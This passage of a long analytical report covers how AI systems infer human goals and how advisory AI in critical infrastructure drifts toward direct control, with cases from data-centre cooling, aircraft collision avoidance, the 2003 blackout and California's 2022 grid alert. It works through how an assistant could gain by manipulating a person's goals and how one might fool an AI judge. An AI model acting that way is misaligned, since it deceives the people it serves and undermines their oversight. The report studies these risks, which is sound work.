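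The correction is to replace P(actions | goal, environment) with P(actions | goal, environment, advice). This requires a record of the advice and an estimate of how people respond to it. The record can be in the third person, such as "The screen in corridor 4 showed 'left'", because the system does not need to know that it wrote the message. Byrnes's proposed self-unaware oracle could in principle make this correction, since it is allowed to represent a screen and its effects on visitors.

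### Observers with no part in the scene

Studies of infants provide evidence that goals can be inferred without a self-model. According to Baker and co-authors, experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others found that infants of six to twelve months attribute goals even to two-dimensional shapes. If a shape has been taking an efficient route around an obstacle and the obstacle changes, infants expect the shape to take whichever route is now most efficient. Given any two of the environment, the action and the goal, they can infer the third. Gergely and co-workers explained this with a scheme that contains only those three elements, without beliefs or desires. Liu and Spelke (2016) treat it as an open question whether infants' earliest understanding of agents centres on the assumption that agents act efficiently.

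Infants can also understand goals that concern another agent's goal. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes infants recognising that one agent is helping or hindering another that is trying to climb a hill. The paper extends inverse planning to such cases, and the observer still has no part in the scene. But infants have bodies and wants of their own, so these studies cannot rule out that infants understand a moving shape by drawing on their own experience of reaching for things.

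Machines are a cleaner test, because their builders decide what goes into them. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to predict the behaviour of simple programs moving around a grid. The network is called ToMnet, after theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others. One part of it summarises a program's past behaviour, another summarises what the program has done so far in the current grid, and a third predicts what it will do next. ToMnet only observes the programs, and Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that an observer of this kind need not be able to perform the behaviour it predicts.

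In one experiment, each program preferred one of four coloured objects, and a fifth of the programs were heavily penalised for moving. ToMnet learned to allow for this penalty. If a program had walked a long way to reach the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in a new grid. If it had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would probably take whatever was nearby next time.

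ToMnet also learned to predict programs very unlike itself. It could see the whole grid, but some of the programs were blind, some saw only the squares around them and had no memory, and others had both limited sight and memory. ToMnet inferred each program's kind from its behaviour. It also separated the sighted programs without memory into those that followed walls on the left and those that followed them on the right, a difference the researchers had not known about.

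The hardest test concerned false beliefs. In the standard children's version, Sally leaves an object in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Rabinowitz and co-authors built a version in which objects sometimes swapped places out of sight of the program ToMnet was observing. They report that ToMnet learned that others can hold false beliefs and act on them.

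ToMnet is therefore good evidence that a system can infer goals, and even mistaken beliefs, without using itself as a model. But the evidence comes only from small grids, and the programs ToMnet observed never reacted to being watched. ToMnet also needed a large amount of training data, which *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists as a limitation.

### Understanding others through oneself

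The case for a self-model comes from a debate about how people understand one another. According to theory-theory, associated with the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, people apply a theory of how minds work, much as they apply a rough theory of how objects fall. According to simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman defended, people imagine themselves in the other person's position and see what they themselves would want or do. In *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022) summarise both views and argue that machines will need to understand themselves to understand others.

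Part of the evidence Langley and colleagues give is an experiment in which children said which of six targets they were aiming at, then fired a toy gun. The experimenter secretly controlled the outcome. When asked what they had intended, typically developing four-year-olds named their original target even if the outcome was different, while autistic children named the actual outcome. Autistic children also tend to have difficulty with the Sally and Anne test, so Langley and colleagues infer that understanding one's own intentions helps with understanding other people's. However, both tasks require a child to distinguish what someone has in mind from what is actually the case. Difficulty with that skill could explain both results, even if neither ability depends on the other.

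A more direct argument is that simulation works in machines. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built game-playing agents that use their own decision rule to infer another player's goal. This rule, called a policy, determines an agent's move from the state of the game, its own goal and its guess about the other player's goal. To infer that goal, the agent runs the same policy from the other player's position and adjusts its guess until the policy would have been likely to produce the move it saw.

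In one of their games, two players collected coins of three colours. Each player had a secret colour, and both players gained from coins of either secret colour but lost from coins of the third. Agents that learned only to predict their partner's next move were right about half the time, yet they collected as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's. Agents that used their own policy to infer the partner's goal collected significantly more of the partner's colour. Across three games, these agents identified the other player's goal in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes, counting a guess only if it stayed correct until the end.

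This shows that simulation is useful, but it is weak evidence that a self-model is necessary. The agent uses its policy to interpret the other player without representing what the policy is, how good it is or what kind of system it belongs to. A chess engine does the same when it predicts an opponent's reply using the same search that it uses to choose its own moves. The agents did need information about which player they controlled, but the researchers supplied it as a labelled input.

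Simulation also requires experience that an adviser may lack. In another of the games, one player had to stand on a switch while the other walked through a door, and an agent could interpret its partner only after learning to play both roles itself. A system that only gives advice has never turned a valve or rushed to finish a shift, so it may have no policy of its own to use in simulating someone who does. Raileanu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes the other player is just like the agent.

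Theory-theorists can therefore accept that simulation is a useful short cut but deny that it is essential. Baker and co-authors note that their equations fit either view. An observer might apply a general theory of rational action, or might run its own planning process in reverse. They suggest testing which of these people do by measuring how someone plans a route and checking whether this predicts how that person interprets other people's routes. Later work on machines has continued to support observers that do not simulate. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* reports that ToMnet+, a successor to ToMnet, predicts where an agent wants to go with over 80 per cent accuracy, although on different tasks from those Raileanu and co-authors used.

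### Why behaviour fits every goal

Both kinds of observer learn about goals by assuming something about how people plan, which is a problem because people plan badly in many ways. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observers cannot use behaviour alone to separate what someone wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

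They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy π is what the person would do in every possible situation. The reward function R specifies how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p is whatever turns the person's values into behaviour, including forgetfulness, bias and haste. These are related by

p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the policy π and has to find both the planner p and the reward function R. This is like being told that two numbers add up to 10 and having to say what they are. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that policy no matter what the person wants.

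Consider an engineer who inspects a pump every morning but sometimes skips Fridays. All of these explanations fit.

| What the engineer wants | How the engineer plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed routine |
| To do exactly what the engineer does each day, including skipping some Fridays | Perfectly |
| To do anything except that | As badly as possible |
| A safe pump | Well, but forgetfully at the end of the week |
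| An unsafe pump | The exact reverse of a good but forgetful planner |

Watching the engineer for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also show that if an AI makes no assumptions about how someone plans, any course of action it takes will, for some possible goal, fall short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

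Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, does not rule out the wrong ones here. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any correct explanation contains enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. From that behaviour, a few more instructions can construct any of the first three explanations in the table, so these are always close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so the explanation that the person wants an unsafe pump is about as simple as the explanation that they want a safe one. These results hold for any programming language in which these few operations are short.

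The explanation that people would accept is probably much longer, because it has to specify when and how people go wrong. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann use such examples to argue that the explanation is longer, but they do not prove it. Their proved result is still enough to show that a preference for simplicity will not reliably find the right goal.

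Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and stays in against Bob. She may want Bob's money and think, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. She makes the same move in both cases, though her goals are opposite. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which goal she had, if they knew what each part of the reasoning meant.

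### Where the missing assumption comes from

People infer one another's goals all the time, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that people did not learn these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. Inverse planning also makes a normative assumption, that people take nearly efficient routes and that their errors are random.

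Likeness to humans could supply the missing assumption. If a machine planned as people do, with the same lapses, it could run its own planner in reverse and would recognise a skipped Friday inspection as forgetfulness. It could interpret the engineer this way without representing anything about itself. A machine that never forgets anything, however, might conclude that the engineer doesn't care about the pump, even if it had a perfect model of itself.

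An AI that resembles people could still misjudge their goals, because people don't fully agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which the order of questions changed how people judged their own values. An AI built to resemble one group would inherit that group's assumptions about everyone else.

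A machine that does not resemble people has to learn how they plan. One way is to watch people whose goals are known and infer how they plan from any difference between their goals and their behaviour. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *AssistanceZero*, using the building game Minecraft. They showed five people a transparent blueprint of a house and recorded them building it, half the time alone and half with an experienced player helping.

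The researchers then compared several models of human builders. Two models that simply planned well predicted people's actions poorly and built far too fast, completing about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions much better but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Combining imitation with planning gave the best overall match, with 44 per cent completed in five minutes. So a machine can learn a good model of how people pursue a goal without being like them. The method still depends on the normative assumption that the participants were trying to build the house in the blueprint, but this is much easier to accept than the assumption that people plan perfectly.

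Language models are also trained on many passages in which people say what they wanted and where they went wrong, such as "I meant to lock the door but I was in a hurry." A model can learn from these how people usually separate goals from mistakes. It must still assume that such statements are evidence about goals, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not justify. But people make the same assumption about one another, and a model can adopt it without any knowledge of itself.

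### People who know that they are being watched

An engineer who doesn't know an AI is watching just inspects the pump. One who wants the AI to learn the routine might point at the gauge, slow down or repeat a step. Interaction can therefore provide evidence that passive observation does not, but the AI has to interpret that evidence differently.

Suppose an AI is trying to work out which of two valves an engineer wants to open, and initially considers them equally likely. The engineer walks in a wide curve towards the left valve. If the engineer is just walking, the probability of taking that curve might be 0.1 when the goal is the left valve and 0.05 when it is the right, so the curve raises the left valve's probability from 0.5 to 0.67. If the engineer is trying to make the goal obvious, the figures might be 0.6 and 0.05, and the curve raises the left valve's probability to 0.92. To choose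 the right calculation, the AI has to represent the engineer's belief that something is watching and trying to learn the goal.

An assistance game is a mathematical model of this situation. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Fern and co-authors (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and co-authors (2016) introduced the idea, the latter under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

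R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the environment, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's action and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ at the start. The assistant does best by finding out what the person wants and then helping to achieve it, so it has a reason to ask questions and to be cautious when it is unsure.

The assistant bases each decision on the history of the game, including its own past actions. This provides the information that was missing in the corridor, where the adviser ignored its own message. It also lets the assistant understand corrections. If the assistant builds a wall too high and the person removes one block, a system can infer the right height from the removal only if it considers who put the block there and why.

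Before the work of Laidlaw and co-authors, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny environments, with about ten possible goals at most. In their Minecraft game, the assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the blueprint, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method barely helped. Early in training, its attempts to place blocks usually failed, so it learned to do almost nothing. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict both the blueprint and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to search for helpful moves.

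The AssistanceZero assistant built about 26 per cent of the house when working with a simulated person, and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3 per cent. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, as it often removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

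These are strong results for a method that many had considered impractical, but a blueprint is an unusually clear goal. Each block is either right or wrong, and the researchers could calculate the reward exactly because they had chosen the house. In principle this avoids the problem with training on users' approval, since deceiving the person does not bring the house closer to the blueprint. For a chatbot, someone would have to decide what goal to use instead of a blueprint. Laidlaw and co-authors suggest having a second language model judge whether the assistant completed a written task. That would reduce the assistant's incentive to deceive the user, but it might still benefit from fooling the judge.

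Assistance games also turn an adviser into an agent, because the assistant chooses its actions for their results. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how such a system might change what people want. In their example, a company's AI shows manipulative advertisements, sees people buy the products and concludes that people really like them. The danger is greater if the AI can anticipate this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant is 99 per cent sure of a person's real goal. It gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that whatever it persuades the person to pursue is what the person really wants. Leaving the person alone is worth 10 points in either case. Persuading the person to pursue something very easy to satisfy, such as a trivial game, is worth 200 points if the new goal counts and 9 if it doesn't. The expected value of persuasion is

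0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91,

so the assistant gains by manipulating the person even though it is almost certain that this is wrong. An assistance game assumes that the person's goal is fixed from the start, but this does not prevent the problem if the assistant's list of possible goals includes one like this.

Developers could keep the part of the system that infers goals and discard the part that pursues them. AssistanceZero already partly separates the two, because it learns to predict the blueprint and the person's actions separately from choosing its own moves. An adviser could use similar predictions to report what a person probably wants, with consequence-invariant training to avoid rewarding it for changing the answer. It would lose some of the benefit of interaction because it could not choose questions for what they would reveal, but ordinary code could still ask a standard question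 whenever two goals were almost equally likely.

### How much self-knowledge each case needs

Passive observation requires none of the four levels of self-model. For example, a program that studies old traffic records to work out where drivers were going needs a model of drivers and roads. If the records predate the program, it can leave itself out of that model without causing errors. Reusing its own planner to model the drivers might reduce the training data it needs, but it can do this without representing the planner.

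When people react to the adviser, it needs the first level, a representation of what its outputs cause. It may also need some of the second and third. Operators who saw an adviser make a bad mistake yesterday are more likely to ignore it today, so their refusal is better evidence of how much they trust it than of their goals. To interpret the refusal correctly, the system needs a record of the adviser's reliability and of what operators believe about it. All of this can still be in the third person, like the message on the screen in corridor 4.

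This is also the case in which understanding people comes closest to steering them. A system can use P(actions | goal, advice) to interpret what people did after receiving advice, but it could also use it to choose the advice most likely to produce a particular action. If developers removed this knowledge to prevent the second use, the error in interpreting people's actions would return. Developers therefore have to rely on how they train the system and on what the scaffold does with its predictions.

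Wishes about the adviser itself require more. Someone might want it to stop sending reminders, to admit when a question is beyond it or to avoid making them dependent on it. The system needs only a description to recognise that an operator is tired of "the program in Building 7", but to act on the wish it also needs the fourth level, identity, to connect that description to its own output.

That connection does not always have to be inside the model. If an operator wants fewer reminders, ordinary code can count them and block any over a limit. This works for wishes that programmers can anticipate and express as rules. It is not enough for a wish such as "be frank with me about my chances", which has to shape the wording of every answer. The scaffold could instead prompt the model to describe what a frank adviser would tell this person, and display the result. The model would then be describing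 an adviser's answer rather than choosing its own, though a capable model might easily work out that the two are the same.

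## How advice becomes control in critical infrastructure

The overheating pump might belong to a town's water supply, which is critical infrastructure. The term covers systems whose failure would quickly endanger public safety, health or the economy, including power grids, transport and telecommunications. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and runs the physical equipment in these systems, from pressure sensors to the controllers that open valves. A fault in it can cause physical damage, such as a burst pipe.

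Much of this equipment already runs under closed-loop control, in which a machine measures, decides and acts without waiting for a person. A thermostat does this for a room, and power companies use automatic generation control to adjust their plants as demand changes. An AI installed to give advice can enter the loop gradually, as later changes leave people with less and less to decide.

### From alarm to automatic action

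A pumping station could use the same AI model in five ways.

| Step | What the machine does | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Signals that a bearing is hot | Find the cause and choose a response |
| Forecast | Estimates the chance that the pump will fail by morning | Decide whether the risk justifies a response |
| Recommended setting | Proposes running the pump at 70 per cent speed | Accept, change or reject the proposal, then adjust the pump |
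| Default unless vetoed | Slows the pump in 60 seconds unless someone objects | Notice a mistake in time and stop it |
| Automatic action | Slows the pump | Set limits beforehand, and switch the system off if necessary |

Only the scaffold differs from one row to the next, and the row alone does not settle how much the operator really decides. To make a real decision, the operator needs enough time, a way to check the machine's output, and the freedom to refuse it without serious penalty. An operator who has an hour but can't see the bearing's temperature can only trust the recommendation. One who can check the recommendation but has to justify every refusal to a manager has a reason to stop checking. In both cases, the operator's decision may be a formality even though the machine only recommends.

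Operators may also defer to a machine even when they have the time and means to disagree. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem the machine didn't flag even though other evidence shows it. People can also wrongly disregard good advice. Both mistakes matter in the four cases below, of which only Google's involves an AI adviser built from neural networks. The others show how people respond to machines and messages when they have little time.

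### Google's cooling system

Data centres need pumps, chillers and cooling towers to keep their computers from overheating. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that recommended settings for this equipment. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the building's energy efficiency. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could screen out recommendations that would break operating limits.

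In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. The saving for the whole building was smaller. Engineers measure a data centre's efficiency by dividing its total energy use by the energy its computers use, so a ratio of 1.20 means an overhead of 20 per cent on top of what the computers use. Evans and Gao reported a 15 per cent cut in this overhead, which would lower a ratio of 1.20 to 1.17.

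Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. They learned, for example, that it was better to spread the cooling load across more machines, but they told the developers that following the advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system, which controls the cooling directly.

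Every five minutes, the AI collects the sensor readings, predicts the effects of possible combinations of settings, and picks the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits. The local control system checks these settings against its own limits and then applies them. This produces 288 decisions a day. If an operator needed two minutes to check each one properly, checking would take more than nine and a half hours a day, so people would be tempted to approve settings without reading them.

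Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent. That is lower than the 40 per cent reported in 2016, but the two figures are hard to compare. The later one measures energy per unit of cooling against past performance, and Google had restricted the new system to a narrower range of settings. The results show that direct control can save a good deal of energy without operators carrying out each change, but they don't establish that it saves more than recommendations do.

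The 2016 system already chose settings for their predicted effect on energy use, so it was an agent within the cooling plant in the way a chess engine is an agent within a game. Direct control removed the person between its choices and the equipment. Operators can still set the limits and leave AI control at any time. Conventional rules then take over smoothly, so it remains easy to refuse the AI's choices.

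The system's actions are harder to check because it chooses among billions of possibilities, and some of its methods surprised the operators. For example, it used winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. The operators welcomed this, but people who didn't anticipate a good strategy may also fail to recognise a bad one. They can still recognise a temperature outside the limits, so much of the human judgement now goes into choosing those limits.

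### Collision warnings that pilots must obey

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, issues two kinds of message. A traffic advisory prompts pilots to look for a nearby aircraft and prepare to respond. A resolution advisory tells them how to change or maintain their vertical speed. If both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

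On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two workstations and noticed the danger too late. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. About seven seconds later, when they had already begun descending, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend.

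The Tupolev's copilot questioned the descent twice, but the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended as well. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions and about 35 seconds to choose between them. They did not take into account that the other crew had probably received the opposite advisory. The BFU found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In October 2002 it recommended that international rules require pilots to follow resolution advisories even against a controller's instructions, unless doing so would be too dangerous.

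Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory from the aircraft's collision avoidance system unless another warning takes precedence, such as one that the aircraft is about to stall. The advisory is therefore in effect an order. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, says pilots should normally begin to respond within five seconds.

There are good reasons for removing the pilots' discretion. They have little chance of checking an advisory, because the aircraft they can see may not be the one that triggered it. In Europe, more than two-thirds of resolution advisories come while the aircraft are still as far apart as air traffic rules require, so many must seem unnecessary. Only later analysis of recorded data can reliably establish which ones were. Refusing an advisory also endangers people in the other aircraft, whose advisory depends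 on both crews cooperating. EUROCONTROL warns that an inappropriate response can create more risk than having no such system.

Pilots did not always follow the advice correctly, even when it was binding. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a 2021 EUROCONTROL study in which crews responded correctly in 58.7 per cent of cases. In 29.8 per cent, they changed course but did not reach the required vertical speed. In the remaining 11.5 per cent, they did nothing, overreacted or did the opposite. When the advisory was to climb or descend, only 33.7 per cent of responses were correct. In most of these errors, crews responded too weakly, which suggests that they more often failed to carry out the advice fully than rejected it.

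Airbus lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre that the collision avoidance system advises on suitably equipped aircraft. *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, describes a 2011 trial in which automation cut the response delay to at most four seconds. Pilots can still take over. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, lists the option to fly the manoeuvre by hand among its requirements in its position paper *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*.

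Few pilots use that option. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of resolution advisories. The rules require crews to follow the advisory, so this isn't evidence of automation bias. It also doesn't show whether the crews would have noticed a wrong manoeuvre. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, maintains in a draft circular that collision-avoidance systems do not diminish a crew's responsibility or authority, but in practice the crew is responsible for a decision made mostly by the machine.

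### The alarm that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where the control room of the utility FirstEnergy had been running without alarms for almost two hours. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the loss of alarms to software that stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm. Nothing warned the operators that the alarm system had failed.

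At 14:32, a neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy about a high-voltage line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's computers had no record of the disconnection. At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed, and the system automatically moved the software to a backup. The software was still stalled, so the backup failed too, 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms still weren't working, and the staff didn't ask the control room about them.

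Other companies and FirstEnergy's own field staff kept calling the control room with reports that contradicted its screens. The operators relied on the outdated information on the screens and discounted the calls. The widespread blackout began a few minutes after 16:00.

This is the half of automation bias that consists of missing what a machine fails to flag. But the operators' reasoning may have been sounder than it looks, given what they believed about the alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault in a given hour, that a working alarm would miss 1 per cent of such faults, and that it never sounds without one. Suppose also that a worried phone call is 20 times as likely if there is a fault. The odds of a fault, after an hour of silence and then a call, are

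(0.1 / 0.9) × 0.01 × 20 = 0.022,

which is a probability of about 2 per cent. If the operator knows that the alarm is dead, its silence is no longer evidence, so the factor of 0.01 disappears. The odds are then 2.2, which is a probability of about 69 per cent. The same phone call deserves to be dismissed in one case and acted on in the other.

An adviser can therefore do harm by giving no advice, if people have learned to take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Keeping a person in charge of every action does not protect against this. FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate measurements, and operators could have searched through its displays by hand if they had known they needed to. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland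 area.

The server failures also stopped FirstEnergy's automatic generation control for two short periods. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that this contributed to the blackout. So on that day, losing a system that only informed people did more damage than losing one that controlled power plants.

The software was only partly to blame. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the North American grid reliability council, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. FirstEnergy's control room depended on alarms but had no alarm to signal their loss. Similarly, the controller at Überlingen did not know that a visual collision warning was unavailable that night, and the system did not indicate it.

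### A text message that moved the grid

In early September 2022, a heat wave pushed California's electricity demand to record levels. On 5 September the grid operator, CAISO, published *Conditions on the grid becoming more strained as heat wave intensifies*, which projected a shortfall of 400 to 3,400 megawatts for the following evening. Demand peaked at 51,426 megawatts at 4:55 p.m. on 6 September, and CAISO declared its highest level of emergency at 5:17 p.m. The state then sent an alert to about 27 million mobile phones, asking people to turn off or reduce nonessential power until 9 p.m. and warning that they might otherwise lose electricity.

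The US Energy Information Administration's *California consumers respond to appeals for electricity conservation during heat wave* (2022) reports that within five minutes of the alert, demand was more than 2,100 megawatts below the forecast made an hour earlier. In the Los Angeles Times' *A text asked millions of Californians to save energy* (2022), Elliot Mainzer, chief executive of the grid operator CAISO, put the reduction at about 2,000 megawatts over 20 to 30 minutes. CAISO did not have to order any blackouts. The alert was a performative prediction, because people's response to it helped prevent the blackouts it warned of.

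The state had no switch in anyone's home, and people could ignore the message with almost no consequence. Yet the response of 2,100 megawatts was about 4 per cent of the day's peak. That averages only 78 watts per phone, roughly the power of an old incandescent bulb. Small voluntary responses add up to a large physical effect when millions of people make them at once. If an AI system had written the message, isolating the system from the grid's equipment would not have reduced that effect.

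A comparison with a forecast is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the forecast may have been wrong for other reasons. Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani (2025), in *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies*, used smart thermostat data to compare households in California with households in neighbouring states. They estimated that the full ten days of appeals, including the phone alert, reduced peak demand by 800 to 1,300 megawatts. Their estimate covers only air conditioning, which may explain part of the difference from the forecast comparison. The households had also volunteered their data, and people who do that may respond to appeals more than others do.

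CAISO began asking people to save electricity on 31 August, and thermostat data show that households were responding less by the third day. In the first six days, people who received only these appeals raised their thermostats by an average of 0.04°F during the relevant hours. After the phone alert, the increase was as much as 0.4°F. An adviser whose routine warnings have little effect may therefore still influence people a great deal when it sounds urgent.

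Some households had joined programmes that automatically adjusted their thermostats when the grid was short of power. They could override the change, so this was the "default unless vetoed" step in practice. During the routine appeals, many did override it, and thermostat settings rose by an average of only 0.4°F. After the phone alert, overrides fell sharply and the average rise was 1.1°F. Households used their veto when they saw little reason to be uncomfortable, but less often once a message had persuaded them that the automatic change was important.

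*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on how effort affects households' responses to requests to save electricity. The timing of the requests was randomised separately for each household. Some households had to reduce their consumption themselves, while others had devices that reduced it automatically unless someone opted out in an app. Anderson and colleagues summarise the finding as an advantage for automation over active responses. People could choose under both arrangements, but whoever sets the default benefits from every household that does nothing.

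In California's emergency, information also led to action by mistake. Cal Advocates' *Preliminary Analysis of California’s Resiliency During the September 2022 Heat Wave* (2022), from the state's consumer advocate for utilities, reports that a dispatcher at a group of municipal utilities misread the highest-level emergency notice as an order to cut power. CAISO had recently changed its alert system, and the final stage of the old one had implied blackouts. The dispatcher told six cities to cut off 46 megawatts. Fire Fighting in Canada's *California faces another day of grid straining extreme heat* put the number of affected customers at about 35,000, none of whom lost power for more than an hour. The dispatcher had time to check with CAISO first but, believing the notice was an order, called only after starting the outages.

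### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Google's operators wanted less work, and aviation authorities wanted better compliance. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that these shifts from advice to control are part of a general pattern, and that systems that act will outperform systems that only advise because acting is faster and teaches them more.

The argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a process can get when only part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. If human approval takes half the time, even an instantaneous machine can only double the speed. As machines improve, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, and companies gain more by removing that person. They may choose a machine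 that is worse in other ways because it is faster or cheaper.

Human checking also becomes less valuable as people lose practice and the machine improves. Gwern's example is a form of chess in which people played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

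Gwern points out that a system able to act can choose what data to learn from, try things out and concentrate on whatever it finds hardest to predict. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool, because it can match the tool by declining to act and do better whenever acting helps. But the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to tell when acting is unhelpful. On a power grid, getting that data might mean causing the failures that the operators want to prevent. The proof also concerns the best possible agent, so it doesn't show that the agent a company actually has would do as well as a tool.

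*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. An AI tool asked for the best plan should consider all the resources its user has, and one of the most useful is the tool itself. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act. It can recommend this without wanting anything. A user could rule such plans out, but a user in a hurry may see no reason to.

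Google's cooling system fits the speed argument well, particularly if "speed" includes saving operators' labour. It is weaker evidence that acting improves learning. Performance improved as the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million, but sensors would have kept recording data even if people had continued making the changes. Google would have had to run an advisory system alongside it for the same nine months to separate the benefit of acting from the benefit of more data.

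Aviation turned to automation because people carried out the advice too weakly or too late. An autopilot that follows a resolution advisory does not need to learn anything from it. Adoption has also been slow. Airbus has fitted the function to all A330s built since April 2012 and all A320-family aircraft built since February 2017, but EUROCONTROL reports that by September 2021 only 33 per cent of A330s and 31 per cent of the A320 family were using it. According to Airbus, many of the others had the necessary equipment and only needed to activate the function. Gwern acknowledges that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. In aviation, inertia seems to have slowed adoption as well.

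In California, advice remained more important than automation, even though automatic thermostat programmes had a much larger effect per household. These programmes contributed less than 10 per cent of the total reduction because few households had joined. Households own the thermostats and have to agree before anyone else can control them. The pressure to automate that Gwern describes still exists, since Anderson and colleagues estimate that even a modest increase in enrolment could be worth millions of dollars.

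The traffic advisory is the clearest case of advice that has not become control. EUROCONTROL tells pilots to use it to look for the other aircraft and forbids them to manoeuvre in response. Traffic advisories often occur when the aircraft are properly separated, and a pilot who manoeuvred could create the conflict that the controller had avoided. The advisory remains advice because the controller, who has a better view of the traffic, is already responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and because the rule against manoeuvring protects that division of responsibility.

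Pilots must not act on a traffic advisory, but newer Airbus aircraft now sometimes do so automatically. If an advisory occurs while the autopilot is levelling off near the altitude the controller assigned, the aircraft climbs or descends more slowly. This prevents many unnecessary resolution advisories, and the aircraft still levels off at the assigned altitude.

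## Safeguards and rules for AI in critical infrastructure

As with the Airbus function, engineers can put firm limits on an AI in a power grid, a water plant or a railway, so that its mistakes do less damage. These limits can be built into wiring or software, but they all depend on someone having foreseen the harm.

### One-way links and interlocks

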